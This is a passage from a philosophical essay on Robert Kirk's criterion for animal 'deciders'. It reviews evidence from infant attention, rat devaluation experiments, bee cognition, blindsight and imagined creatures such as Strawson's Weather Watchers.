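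Ten weeks is a reasonable estimate for when the change starts, but it continues for months afterwards. *Attention control in preterm and term 5-month-old infants* cites an experiment in which three-month-olds reliably looked away from a face towards something at the side, while two-month-olds did not. *Automatic Detection of Attention Shifts in Infancy* found that sticky fixations were already rare in the babies it tested, possibly because the new target was closer to the middle of the screen than in earlier studies. It also found that younger babies' eye movements tended to fall short of the target, so part of their difficulty may be in moving their eyes rather than deciding where to look. *Early Visual Attention in Preterm and Fullterm Infants* reports that the largest gains come at three to four months and that babies don't reach adult levels before five or six months.

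A baby who looks away from something also does not necessarily choose where to look. *Attention control in preterm and term 5-month-old infants* explains that most researchers think the stimulus drives babies' first successes at looking away. A three-month-old who turns from a face to a flashing light may simply have responded to the stronger stimulus. *An Integrated Perspective on Spatio-Temporal Attention and Infant Language Acquisition* describes an experiment in which four-month-olds still took longer to look away from a complex picture than from a simple one.

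How well a baby controls its gaze also depends on what it is looking at. *Parsing eye-tracking data of variable quality to provide accurate fixation duration estimates* reports that babies scan still pictures in a more controlled way by three or four months, but may still get stuck on moving ones. When a picture flickers, they go back to the scanning pattern of younger babies, according to *Individual Differences in Infant Oculomotor Behavior*. Many researchers credit the improvement to voluntary control by an area at the front of the brain, but the same work calls this explanation "speculative". The evidence therefore supports Kirk's date less strongly than his claim that control develops gradually. If a baby becomes a decider by gaining control of its gaze, it probably does so over several months, and more slowly for some sights than for others.

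### Could a decider do without language?

Interpreting, assessing and choosing all seem to involve thoughts and concepts, and some philosophers think that only language users have those. If they are right, either cats are not deciders or Kirk has described deciders wrongly. He discusses three versions of this objection.

In *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), Gareth Evans divides the mind into two systems. The informational system covers perception, memory and communication, and we share the first two with other animals. Humans also have a system for reasoning and applying concepts. Evans thinks an animal's inner states can carry information because they are linked to its behaviour in useful ways, but that only the reasoning system makes beliefs and judgements possible. Kirk takes him to assume, without much argument, that this system requires language.

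Kirk objects that this puts ticks and chimpanzees in the same class, even though a chimpanzee may work out what to do and a tick may not. He also points out that when we put a thought into words, the words don't appear at random. Something that deserves to be called thinking usually comes first, and much of it is unconscious. Kirk sees no reason why similar thinking in an animal without language couldn't lead to an intelligent action. This shows that Evans hasn't ruled out such thinking, but not that any animal does it.

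In a 1998 book, the philosopher José Bermúdez argues that we identify something as an object for reasons, so the judgement can be justified or unjustified. He adds that a creature without language can't provide any justification for its inferences, and concludes that it has no concepts in the full sense. Kirk replies that drawing a justified inference is much easier than stating the justification. A small child who hears the shower and concludes that her father is in the bathroom may have good grounds for thinking so, even if she couldn't explain what makes them good.

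Kirk's animal example is Betty, a captive New Caledonian crow that bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a vertical tube. He thinks such crows have the full concept of an object, or something close to it. Crows of this species also bend twigs when they make tools, so Betty may have understood less about the wire than her success suggests. But Bermúdez grants that animals can have what he calls proto-beliefs, which is all Kirk needs. They disagree here mostly about how to use the words "belief" and "concept".

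Kirk supports his looser use of "concept" by listing what having one typically involves. Someone who has the concept of a rabbit can typically use the word, tell rabbits from other things, recognise them as rabbits and treat them appropriately. She also has beliefs about where rabbits live, and expects them to eat lettuces and run from foxes. A fox lacks the word but may have much of the rest. Kirk therefore thinks that having a concept is a matter of degree, and that language makes a vast difference but doesn't create a sharp break.

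Donald Davidson's argument is more ambitious, because it denies animals thoughts of any kind. Kirk sets it out as follows:

1. A creature that has thoughts must have beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs must have the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief must belong to a community of speakers.
4. So a creature that has thoughts must belong to a community of speakers.

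The argument is valid, so rejecting its conclusion means rejecting a premise, and Kirk rejects the second. Davidson defends that premise by saying that nobody can have a belief without understanding that it might be mistaken, and that we grasp the contrast between truth and error only by interpreting what other people say. Kirk thinks this gets the order wrong, because babies probably have beliefs for some time before they can think about them as beliefs, which may require some language.

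He concedes that a creature with beliefs must sometimes be able to tell that something has gone wrong. He describes a dog that fetches its master's walking boots, only to find him settling down to watch television. The dog can notice that things haven't turned out as it expected without having the concepts of belief, truth or falsehood. It can find out that it was wrong from what happens around it, without needing other speakers.

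This answers Davidson's claim that only speech could reveal an error, but noticing a mismatch can be very simple. A device that followed the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning would register one just by adjusting its stored number, and nobody would credit it with beliefs on those grounds. Davidson could say that the dog does no more than this. Kirk needs an ability somewhere between adjusting a number and thinking about one's own beliefs. The dog would have it if its surprise, together with what it wanted, affected what it did next. For example, it might drop the boots and fetch its lead, or give up and lie down. Whether the dog itself has discovered the error depends on how its surprise is connected with its goals and choices, so Kirk's reply to Davidson relies on his notion of integration.

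Davidson also argues that without speech, nothing settles exactly what a creature thinks. Kirk accepts that we can describe animals' thoughts only roughly. A dog has no idea of calcium or skeletons, so its idea of a bone may be closer to "gnawable thing". The dog also connects bones with burying and digging up, which gives it something like a small theory about them. Theories usually consist of sentences, which might seem to be another reason to think that deciders need language. Kirk replies that artificial neural networks can store and process information without anything like sentences. He admits that nobody has a convincing network model of a whole decider, so his reply shows only that explanations other than an inner language are possible.

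### The intentional stance

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett offers a way of avoiding most of these questions. In what he calls the *intentional stance*, we treat a thing as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world, and what it ought to want, and we predict that it will act to get what it wants. Dennett says that if we can predict a thing's behaviour this way, reliably and in enough detail, it really does have beliefs, and we don't have to look inside it to find out.

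We predict magpies this way all the time. The bird wants the egg and thinks a man is coming, so it will probably snatch the egg or leave. Kirk would make the same prediction, but he doesn't think its success is enough to show that the bird decides. He accepts what he calls the *moderate realism* of everyday psychology, the view that ordinary mental words imply something about what goes on inside a creature as well as about its behaviour. On this view, if the magpie decided to leave, some process inside it was the deciding. If we discovered that an enormous table of ready-made responses controlled the bird, Kirk would conclude that it had never decided anything, however well the intentional stance had worked. He supports this with imagined machines whose behaviour matches a person's.

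Kirk also asks less of deciders than Dennett seems to ask of believers, since many deciders have no full-blown beliefs or desires. Dennett's method starts by assuming that the creature is rational, whereas Kirk wants to find out whether it is. A decider must be rational to the extent that its behaviour, guided by its information, tends to help it achieve its goals, but it doesn't have to be able to give reasons.

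Dennett's approach is easier to apply because most evidence about animals is behavioural. Lee and colleagues, for example, could time a magpie's response but couldn't see it assessing anything. Kirk's approach is better when two explanations predict the same behaviour. Dennett's intentional stance can't distinguish a bird that weighs danger against food from one whose two running totals trigger fixed responses, if both behave the same way. That difference matters in deciding whether the information is for the bird, even if only a neuroscientist could detect it.

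### How much does the vagueness matter?

Kirk admits that he hasn't made integration as clear as he would like. At the end of the chapter, he attributes this to the way everyday psychological concepts depend on one another. A full account of integration would have to include all the commonplaces that connect believing, wanting, perceiving and acting, and he thinks nobody could write them all down.

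In his review of the book, Hauser complains about similar language in Kirk's account of conscious perception, which Kirk also describes as an integrated process that we should think of as a whole. Hauser says Kirk can explain this only with the metaphor of "a dimension or domain of activity". His complaint concerns what deciders need to be conscious, so it doesn't apply directly to the six capacities. But it raises the suspicion that Kirk uses "integrated" in place of an explanation he doesn't have.

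For animals, a partial remedy is to ask how widely a piece of information can affect what the animal does. If the sight of a man only ever makes a magpie fly away, the information has one fixed use. If it can also make the magpie wait, hide its food or take a different route to its nest, depending on what the bird is after, the information is available for many purposes. It would be stronger evidence of integration if the magpie used the information sensibly in a combination of circumstances it had never met. Integration in this sense comes in degrees, as Kirk says the six capacities do, and researchers could agree on how to measure it.

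This leaves open what counts as the whole system. In some patients, surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Under special conditions, one half may answer "yes" to a question while the other answers "no". Kirk suggests counting each half, together with the rest of the body, as a decider, although in most situations the patient is a single decider. If so, two deciders can share one body, and the skin doesn't mark a system's boundary.

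Nation states raise the opposite problem. France receives information, interprets it, assesses its situation and makes decisions, but people do all of this on its behalf, so one could argue that France has no information of its own. Kirk thinks there is no definite answer, and this doesn't worry him. That attitude is reasonable for France, since very little depends on whether a country perceives. It is harder to accept for a newborn baby or a prawn, because Kirk thinks only deciders can have conscious experiences.

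## Tests of whether an animal acts on what it knows

Kirk says there is "no algorithm guaranteed to do the trick" when we want to find out whether a prawn or a newborn baby is a decider. In his view, we have to study the creature, form a hypothesis about what it needs or wants, interfere with its surroundings, check, and try again. This is reasonable, but he doesn't say which kinds of interference would distinguish a choice from a triggered response. Psychologists who train rats have worked on that problem since about 1980, and two of their tests come close to what Kirk needs.

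### Two conditions for a goal-directed act

In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set two conditions. An act must depend on both the animal's knowledge of what the act brings about and its current desire for that outcome. Researchers call an act that meets both conditions *goal-directed*. They contrast it with a *habit*, which a familiar sight or sound triggers regardless of what the animal currently wants. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* gives much the same criteria.

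You press a lift button because you think it will bring the lift and you want to go up. You wouldn't press it if you learnt that the lift was broken or remembered that your meeting was downstairs. Someone who presses it anyway is acting out of habit.

Heyes and Dickinson defended their conditions against critics in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). They argue that beliefs and desires can be attributed to almost anything, including a sunflower that turns to the light and a mimosa that folds its leaves when touched. Such an attribution is credible only if someone can say when it would be wrong. It is not enough that the behaviour suits the animal's way of life, because evolution can make a reflex look rational in the conditions it evolved for. To tell the difference, an experimenter has to arrange conditions in which the usual connections fail.

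In one experiment, a pigeon had learnt that a small visual signal came before food, and it pecked at the signal. The experimenter then withheld the food whenever it pecked, and the pigeon gradually stopped. Once it had stopped, food followed the signal again, which started it pecking again. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff suggested that an animal in this position might still believe that approaching food works, since it sometimes gets some. Heyes and Dickinson reply that the pigeon gets its food when it holds back, and that this success starts it pecking again. A bird that pecked because it believed pecking brought food would have no reason to resume after getting food by holding back. The pigeon may still be a decider in the rest of its life, but it doesn't seem to control this pecking in Kirk's sense.

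### Making the food unwelcome

The main test of the second condition is *outcome devaluation*, which Adams and Dickinson developed. It has three steps:

1. A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the experimenter makes the pellets unwelcome. The rat eats some and then receives lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick, or it simply eats pellets until it is full.
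3. The rat goes back to the lever, which now delivers nothing, and the experimenter counts how often it presses.

The second step takes place elsewhere so that the rat never associates the lever itself with feeling sick. The third step leaves out the food so that the rat can't learn anything new from an unpleasant pellet. If the rat presses less than one that still likes pellets, it must have combined two things it learnt separately, namely that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now bad. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes research showing that moderately trained rats do press less.

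An experiment in *Stimulus control of habits* shows why the test has to leave out the food. Rats learnt which of two levers to press in response to each of two signals. Some then received lithium chloride after eating sucrose pellets, and others received a harmless salt solution. The treatment made the first group eat far fewer pellets. Yet when the levers delivered nothing, the two groups pressed about equally, and mostly on the correct lever. The rats that disliked the pellets pressed less only when the levers delivered them again. If the researchers had run only the test with food, they might have concluded that the rats were acting on what they expected.

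A rat might also press less because it felt unwell or had lost its appetite. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes a test that controls for this, called two-action devaluation. The rat learns to press a lever for pellets and to pull a chain for sugar solution. The experimenter then lets it have its fill of one of them and offers it both the lever and the chain. An unwell rat would do less of both. If a rat full of pellets leaves the lever and pulls the chain, it remembers which action brings which food.

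### What long training does

In *Variations in the Sensitivity of Instrumental Responding to Reinforcer Devaluation* (1982), Adams compared rats that had earned 100 food rewards by pressing a lever with rats that had earned 500. Making the food unwelcome reduced pressing in the first group but not in the second. The usual explanation is that rats first press to get the food, but repetition strengthens a direct link between the lever and the press until the sight of the lever is enough to make them press out of habit.

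*Motivational control after extended instrumental training* suggests a different explanation for at least some cases. Rats learnt to press a lever for food pellets while hungry, and the researchers tested some of them when they were no longer hungry. After moderate training, these rats pressed less only if they had eaten the pellets while not hungry between training and testing. After long training, even that experience made no difference. In a second experiment, the change depended on how much experience the rats had of eating the pellets while hungry, not on how long they had practised pressing. A rat that keeps pressing may therefore have learnt too strongly to value the food, rather than stopped caring what the lever does.

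Long training does not always have this effect. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats pressed one lever for alcohol. They pressed it less if they were allowed alcohol just before the test, both after 50 training sessions and after at least 100. On average, the reduction didn't differ significantly between the two stages, though some rats became more sensitive to the earlier alcohol and others less. The number of sessions alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a rat is acting out of habit.

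### Breaking the link between act and outcome

The other test, *contingency degradation*, changes what the act achieves and leaves the food as good as ever. We can measure how much difference pressing makes by

ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press)

Suppose a rat's press brings a pellet with probability 0.05, and a moment without a press never brings one. Then ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.05. The experimenter now adds free pellets, delivered with probability 0.05 in moments when the rat doesn't press. A press is as likely to bring a pellet as before, but ΔP is now 0, so the rat would get just as many pellets by sitting still. Animals trained in the ordinary way press less when this happens, as *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains.

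The two tests can give different results. *Reconsolidation of a well-learned instrumental memory* describes rats given the drug MK-801 in connection with a session that reactivated their memory of pressing. They remained sensitive to a loss in the food's value but seemed less sensitive to a change in what pressing achieved. This may be because their remaining behaviour was conditioned approach, which food draws out of an animal without the animal knowing what its act brings about. Researchers usually count poking the nose into the place where food arrives as conditioned approach, and rats also do this less often once the food has lost its value. So passing the devaluation test alone doesn't establish that an animal meets Heyes and Dickinson's first condition.

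### What a passed test says about Kirk's criterion

None of Kirk's reflex types could pass both tests, because none can learn a new response such as pressing a lever. A mechanism that strengthened whatever act came before a reward could learn to press, but it would keep the rat pressing for pellets that had made it sick, at least until a press delivered another pellet. A rat that stops at once has had no chance to acquire a trigger for this situation, because it has not encountered the lever since it came to dislike the pellets.

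This makes a passed test good evidence that at least some of the rat's information is for the rat, as Kirk's kind of perception requires. The rat's knowledge of the lever affects its behaviour through what it wants, and it combines two pieces of information from different occasions to suit a new situation. The two-action version also requires it to choose between alternatives.

The tests reveal much less about the processes inside the rat. *Goal-Directed Behavior and Instrumental Devaluation* presents a computer model of the brain areas involved, in which seeing the lever activates a representation of the food. The strength of that activation depends on the animal's current state, and the activation makes one action more likely than another. In a crude version, the link from lever to pellets might have a strength of 0.8, and the appetite for pellets might be 1 in a hungry rat and 0.1 in a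 full one. Multiplying the two gives a tendency to press of 0.8 before the meal and 0.08 after it.

This calculation may be an assessment of the situation, or only a slightly longer chain of causes. Kirk could accept that assessing is no more than such a chain in a simple animal, since he asks only for rudimentary capacities. But a device that did only this calculation wouldn't have the integration he requires. We would also want to know whether the rat could use its knowledge of the lever for something else, such as avoiding the lever when the noise might wake a cat. Passing the tests makes integration more likely but doesn't show how far it extends.

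### Failed tests and human habits

A failed test is harder to interpret, because the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. Heyes and Dickinson give the example of rats that learn to press for sugar solution while hungry. Thirst changes how these rats behave only if they have already had the sugar solution and food pellets while thirsty. If the other rats' pressing stayed the same, an experimenter could conclude that they were not pressing for the sake of the drink. But they may be acting on a desire for the drink without knowing what it is worth to them when they are thirsty.

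Research on people shows how easy it is to mistake a goal for a habit. Tricomi and colleagues (2009) had people press keys for two snacks, then eat one of them until they no longer wanted it. Those trained for three days kept pressing for that snack more than those trained for one day. The experiment had only 31 participants, but it was the first to show this effect of long training in humans.

De Wit and colleagues tried to produce such an effect in five experiments and failed each time. In one, 74 students learnt to avoid mildly unpleasant electric shocks to their wrists by pressing foot pedals. A white shape on the left or right of a screen signalled a shock to the wrist on that side. One group had six training trials and the other had 99. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that it would receive no more shocks. Anyone who still pressed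 the pedal for that wrist would be showing a habit, but longer training didn't make this more common. Two of the other experiments used Tricomi's task.

Two later teams also found no effect of training length with that task. Most people in both groups kept pressing for the snack they had eaten too much of, so the teams concluded that even one day of training could create a habit. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, offer a simpler explanation. Nobody had to eat the snacks during the test, so a participant who felt full might still want to earn some for later. Others might press because they were bored or thought a high score would look good.

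To test this, Vázquez-Millán and colleagues replaced the snacks with money and made one of the two outcomes cost the participants money instead of earning it. They analysed data from 107 students, 55 with one day of training and 52 with three. Training length again had no effect, but now most people in both groups adjusted their behaviour. Habit-like pressing was more common among people who had misunderstood the instructions and among those for whom the devaluation had worked less well. The team found a similar link with ineffective devaluation when they reanalysed the data from the two earlier studies.

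Contingency tests have the same difficulty with humans. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* reports two experiments in which the amount of earlier training did not affect how people responded. Time pressure seems to help reveal habits. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, people had to switch between two sets of learned behaviours. Those with more practice favoured their most practised behaviours when they responded within about 0.5 to 1 second, but the difference between them and people with less practice had largely gone by 2.5 to 3 seconds. People may therefore form habits that they can override when they have time.

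Acting from habit does not cast doubt on a person's perception. A man who drives to his old house after moving still uses what he sees to stay on the road, and he can turn round when he notices his mistake. Similarly, a rat that fails the devaluation test after long training may still make decisions, despite having one bad habit.

### Bees that match colours and smells

Kirk discusses bees in more detail than any other insect, because one experiment seemed to show them thinking. In *The Concepts of "Sameness" and "Difference" in an Insect* (2001), Martin Giurfa and colleagues trained honeybees in a Y-shaped maze. A bee passed a disc at the entrance, say a blue one, then reached a fork with a blue disc at one turning and a yellow disc at the other. The sugar was behind the disc that matched the one at the entrance. Bees quickly learnt to choose the matching disc, and they could also learn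 to match smells, such as lemon and mango, or black-and-white patterns of lines or circles.

When the researchers switched to stimuli the bees had not trained on, bees that had learnt to match colours could match patterns straight away, and the rule even carried over from smells to colours. Other bees learnt the opposite rule, to choose whatever differed from the sample. Memorising particular colours and smells wouldn't explain these results, because the bees applied what they had learnt to new stimuli.

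Kirk finds this remarkable but doesn't think we must therefore call bees deciders. He suggests that they could still be triggered reflex systems with acquired conditions, like his imagined dragonfly, but with a very sophisticated front end. The bee's nervous system might repeatedly run simple checks on sensory input, such as whether a pattern is like an earlier one, and the result might then trigger a response. He points out that even a simple word processor does something like abstraction when it searches for text using a "joker" character that stands for any letter.

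The word processor is a loose comparison, but a more specific mechanism fits his suggestion. Suppose a bee's brain responds more weakly to anything it has just met. At the fork, the matching disc might then produce a response of 0.6 and the other disc 1. To follow the rule of sameness, the bee would only have to learn to go where the response is weaker. To follow the rule of difference, it would learn to go where the response is stronger. This would work at once for a new colour or smell. Cope and colleagues (2018), in *Abstract Concept Learning in a Simple Neural Network Inspired by the Insect Brain*, built a model on this principle that could learn both rules. The model shows that bees could learn the rules without a concept of sameness that they could use for anything else, though it doesn't prove that they learn them this way.

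Kirk treats the bees' sense of time in the same way. He cites Gallistel's evidence that bees learn when a source has nectar and visit it at that time of day. On Kirk's view, an inner clock may just reach eight o'clock and trigger the flight to a scientist's breakfast marmalade. This is possible, but we could say much the same of a rat pressing a lever if we had never tried making its food unwelcome. To find out, we would need to test whether a bee still leaves at eight after finding the same marmalade foul somewhere else at six. We can't learn this from matching experiments, because they leave the value of the sugar unchanged.

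### Bees that move a ball

In *Bumblebees Show Cognitive Flexibility by Improving on an Observed Complex Behavior* (2017), Olli Loukola and colleagues gave bumblebees a task unlike anything they do in nature. To get sugar solution, a bee had to move a small ball to a marked spot in the middle of a platform. The bees first learnt where the ball had to be. Some then watched another bee or a model bee move it there, some saw a hidden magnet move it, and some saw no demonstration. Those that had watched a bee or a model learnt the task best.

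During the demonstrations, three balls sat at different distances from the middle, and the demonstrator always moved the farthest one because the nearer two were stuck down. When the observers had their turn, all three balls could move. The observers usually took the nearest, even when it was a different colour from the one they had seen moving, so they were not copying the demonstrator's route or choosing the ball they had watched.

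This is better evidence for goal-directed behaviour than matching colours, because the bees seem to have learnt what result they needed and found a shorter way to it. The result fits Heyes and Dickinson's first condition but doesn't establish that the bees met it. Bees that had learnt to expect sugar in the middle would spend more time there and might meet the nearest ball first. An attraction to balls and an attraction to the middle could then explain much of their behaviour. The experiment also didn't test the second condition, since the bees wanted sugar throughout.

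Bridges and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees Socially Learn Behaviour Too Complex to Innovate Alone*, used a box that took two steps to open. A bee had to push one tab out of the way, for no reward, before it could push another and reach the sugar. Some bees learnt both steps by watching a trained bee. They may have understood that the first push made the second possible, or the sight of the second tab coming free may have become attractive in itself because it came just before the sugar.

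Adapting the rat experiment to bees could settle this. Bees would learn to move a ball for syrup with one scent and push a tab for syrup with another. The experimenter would then give them one of the syrups with something harmful added, away from both devices, and finally offer the ball and the tab without syrup. If the ball's syrup had been the harmful one, a bee that left the ball alone on its first visit but still pushed the tab would meet the second condition. Letting bees eat their fill would be a less reliable way to change what they want, because a forager collects food for its colony as well as for itself.

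There is some evidence from another insect, the cricket. In *Development of Behavioural Automaticity by Extended Pavlovian Training in an Insect*, Mizunami and colleagues (2019) taught crickets to associate a smell with water. Crickets that had then drunk their fill responded less to the smell, but only if their training had been short. This looks like the pattern Adams found in rats. However, the crickets' actions during training did not bring them the water, so the experiment tests whether the response to a learnt signal depends on present thirst, not whether an act depends on its expected result.

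### Do bees have simple beliefs?

The philosopher Peter Carruthers credits bees with much more than Kirk does. In *On Being Simple Minded* (2004), he argues that they have simple beliefs and desires. His main evidence is that a bee can use the same information for several purposes. After finding a patch of flowers, it can fly straight home, return later for more nectar, or dance to show other bees the distance and direction. What it does depends on both where it takes the flowers to be and what it is trying to do. Carruthers thinks that states which combine in this way deserve to be called beliefs and desires.

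Carruthers also uses an experiment in which bees danced to report sugar on a boat in the middle of a lake. Other bees ignored the dances, but more of them responded as the boat got nearer to the far shore. They seemed to compare the reported place with what they knew about the lake and reject it as unlikely. However, *Honeybees Do Not Reject Dances for "Implausible" Locations* (Wray et al., 2008) found that bees did respond to dances for a site on a lake, so Carruthers's case is better without this example.

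Heyes and Dickinson ask how we could know that a bee's "cognitive map", its inner record of where things are, means anything to the bee and not only to the scientist. They would accept the map as a belief if it controlled behaviour that was rational given what the map represents. But bees evolved to fly home and dance, so these behaviours may look rational for other reasons. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* makes a related point about rats in mazes. Finding one's way may depend on special-purpose spatial mechanisms, which is one reason researchers switched from mazes to levers.

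Kirk and Carruthers address slightly different questions. Kirk rightly argues that the evidence doesn't force us to see bees as deciders. But if behaviour alone can't settle whether something is a decider, as he holds, then a cat's behaviour doesn't force us to see it as one either. Carruthers asks which explanation is best, and the varied ways bees use a remembered place count in favour of his. If an independent trigger governed each use, it would be a coincidence that they all relied on the same location. Present evidence gives reasonable support to the view that bees have some information of their own about places, and weaker support to the view that they weigh up what to do with it.

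### The zombie bee

Carruthers doesn't think bees are conscious. On his theory, a conscious experience has to be available to thoughts about one's own mental states, and bees are very unlikely to have such thoughts. Other philosophers, including Michael Tye and Fred Dretske, think it is enough if sensory information can directly shape a creature's beliefs about the world. Tye concludes that honeybees are conscious, because they learn from what they sense and change their behaviour to suit their goals.

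In *Insects and the Problem of Simple Minds*, Sean Allen-Hermanson suggests that even on Tye's own theory, bees may be "natural zombies", animals that get about by their senses but experience nothing. Unlike the zombies in Kirk's early papers, a natural zombie needn't be physically like anything conscious. His argument relies on *blindsight*, in which people with damage to the main visual area of the brain say they see nothing in part of their view but can often guess correctly what is there.

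Allen-Hermanson argues that Tye's view faces a dilemma. If bees have no beliefs, the theory implies that they aren't conscious. If they do have beliefs, then people with blindsight, who process information in a very similar way, may have such beliefs about what they say they don't see. He assumes that these people don't consciously see it, so such beliefs can't be enough for consciousness. He therefore stays neutral on whether bees have beliefs.

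Allen-Hermanson also proposes a test for bees, based on experiments with monkeys that had lost the main visual area on one side of the brain. These monkeys could touch a light that flashed on their affected side. But in another task, where they could also press a square that meant "no light", they pressed the square after such flashes. In the bee version, a bee would first learn to land on whichever artificial flower had lit up. Then it would have to land on a blue pad elsewhere if a flower had lit up, and on a yellow pad if none had. He suspects that bees would manage the first task and fail the second, as the monkeys did on their affected side.

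The bees in the Y-shaped maze give some reason to doubt that prediction, because they chose a turning based on something they had seen earlier at the entrance. Bees also seem able to respond to an empty display. In *Numerical Ordering of Zero in Honey Bees* (2018), Howard and colleagues trained bees to choose the picture with fewer shapes, and the bees then tended to choose a blank picture over one with shapes in it. If bees failed the test with the pads, the rule might simply be too hard for them to learn. Allen-Hermanson himself acknowledges that bees have trouble sorting complex patterns, and that their brains don't seem to have anything like the monkeys' visual area.

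Even if Allen-Hermanson is right about consciousness, bees could still perceive in Kirk's full sense, which doesn't require experience. Allen-Hermanson's examples of what bees can't do are more relevant to Kirk's criterion: bees learn a flower's smell only while sitting on it, and they sting whatever is moving quickly, apparently without keeping track of who provoked them. If so, bees use information about an attacker in one fixed way, but information about a flower's location in several. A bee might then use what it knows about flowers to guide itself but merely react to an attacker.

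## Perceivers who cannot act, and perception without awareness

The tests for rats and bees all rely on the animal doing something. Kirk's criterion similarly counts information as being for a creature only if the creature can use it to guide its own behaviour. By this criterion, a creature that could do nothing would perceive nothing in the full sense. Yet a paralysed patient sees the ceiling above the bed, and it seems possible to imagine creatures that watch the world all their lives but can never act.

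### The Weather Watchers

In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson describes such creatures, the Weather Watchers, which are rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the local weather. They have sensations, beliefs and hopes, but they can't move or signal and have no tendency to try. Strawson wanted to show that having a mind doesn't depend on behaviour. If his story makes sense, a Weather Watcher can see a dark cloud without being able to act on what it sees.

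Kirk treats the Weather Watchers as creatures that can control neither their thoughts nor their bodies. Such a creature couldn't describe a cloud it saw, even silently to itself, because that would be using the information. It also couldn't decide whether to keep thinking about the cloud. Kirk concludes that the sight of the cloud would affect the creature only as light affects the film in a camera.

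This reply works for some Weather Watchers but not others. If one of them can turn its attention from the cloud to the wind, or try to remember how yesterday's storm began, it has some control over its own mental activity. Kirk counts mental acts as behaviour, so he can accept that this creature perceives.

The difficult case is a Weather Watcher whose thoughts just happen to it. Suppose it sees the cloud, remembers that clouds of this shape brought hail, expects hail and dreads it. None of these steps requires a decision. People often think this way too. For example, we don't choose to believe that it is raining when we see rain. The information about the cloud has combined with the creature's memories and with what it cares about, which never happens in a roll of film. In Kirk's terms, the creature interprets what it sees and assesses its situation but can't choose what to do.

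It would be strange to deny that this information is for the Weather Watcher. Kirk could reply that evolution would be unlikely to produce such a creature, since senses that never affected behaviour would bring no advantage. That is a good reason to look for control of behaviour when we study real animals, but it doesn't show that perception requires it.

### Paralysis and forgetting

Kirk admits that paralysed people present a difficulty for his account. He first replies by treating people who can control their bodies as the central cases of perception and paralysed people as peripheral ones. Paralysed people resemble the central cases closely enough to count as perceivers, because something has interfered with their control, much as a paralysing drug would. He also argues that they can still start and direct trains of thought. If someone can't do even that, Kirk doubts whether they are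 a decider at all.

The first stage is weak. If paralysed people count as perceivers because their internal processes are like other people's, then those processes seem to matter more than control of the body. The first stage also fits someone paralysed in an accident better than someone who has never been able to move. The second stage is better because it applies to both.

There is some evidence that people keep this kind of control. In 1947, the anaesthetist Scott Smith had colleagues paralyse him completely with a form of curare while they kept him breathing. Afterwards he could tell them what they had said and done. He had taken in information that he could use only later, so "can use" should include later use.

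In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues studied a woman who showed no outward sign of awareness after a brain injury. They asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her house. A scanner showed activity in the same areas of her brain as in healthy volunteers imagining the same things. Critics suggested that the words might have set off this activity automatically, although it lasted the full half-minute of each task. If she was following the instructions, she heard them and used them to control her thoughts, which is all Kirk requires.

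Kirk's reply to Conee is the most convincing, since even people with severe memory loss must retain information for long enough to pick up a teacup. He thinks Conee's conception of memory is too narrow, because being unable to tell someone what you saw a moment ago doesn't show that you retained nothing. We can add that by the end of the word "teacup", a listener must still have some trace of its first syllable, or she has heard only "cup". A real counterexample would be a person who retained nothing from one instant to the next, and it is hard to say what such a person could perceive.

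### Seeing without knowing it

Kirk doesn't mention experience in the criterion and thinks perception need not be conscious. The best-known evidence comes from blindsight, the ability of some people with brain damage to respond to things they say they can't see. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* describes early experiments by Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues with a patient known as DB. They flashed a light in the blind part of his visual field and asked him to move his eyes to where he guessed it had been. His eyes went to roughly the right place only some of the time. When he pointed instead, he was much more accurate, especially with larger lights. He also did well above chance at telling an X from an O and a horizontal line from a vertical one.

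Subliminal perception occurs in people with undamaged brains. If an experimenter flashes a word too briefly for people to report it, the word still affects how they then read an ambiguous one. *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995) gives a related example. People who have only counted the vowels in a list of words may not recognise the words afterwards, but they are more likely to complete "rea-" as "reason" if "reason" was on the list.

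These cases don't clearly meet Kirk's criterion. DB decides to point because somebody asks him to, and the position of the light helps guide his finger. But he can't use that information for much else, and he can use it only by guessing. Block cites the psychologist Anthony Marcel's remark that a thirsty blindsight patient would not reach for a glass of water in the blind part of his visual field. Block adds that such patients probably can't make out shapes well enough to pick out a glass anyway. So blindsight may show only that information can guide a particular movement without awareness, not that it can guide a person's decisions in general.

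Kirk points out that people in these experiments are conscious in other ways. They hear the instructions, for example, and most blindsight patients see normally in the rest of their visual field. He therefore leaves open whether a creature with no conscious perception at all could be a decider. He also allows that the laws of nature might make every evolved decider conscious, and claims only that the definition of a decider doesn't guarantee it.

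### The rabbitoid

To show what else conscious perception might need, Kirk compares a rabbit with an imaginary animal he calls a rabbitoid. When a rabbit sees lettuces, it can go and eat them. If a fox appears far away, the rabbit may carry on eating, but if the fox is close, it runs. The rabbitoid's eyes and ears collect the same information, but this goes into its memory, and the rabbitoid has to call it up before using it. It has to keep asking itself what is in front of it and where its paws are.

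Such an animal would be in constant danger. If it checked its memory for foxes every ten seconds, a fox running at 10 metres a second could cover 100 metres between checks. Checking more often would distract it from eating. Kirk considers whether the information could instead come to mind by itself. If it did so at random, the rabbitoid might think of lettuces while a fox was chasing it. If it came to mind only by association with what the rabbitoid was already thinking about, a fox stalking it quietly would prompt no thought that could bring the information to mind.

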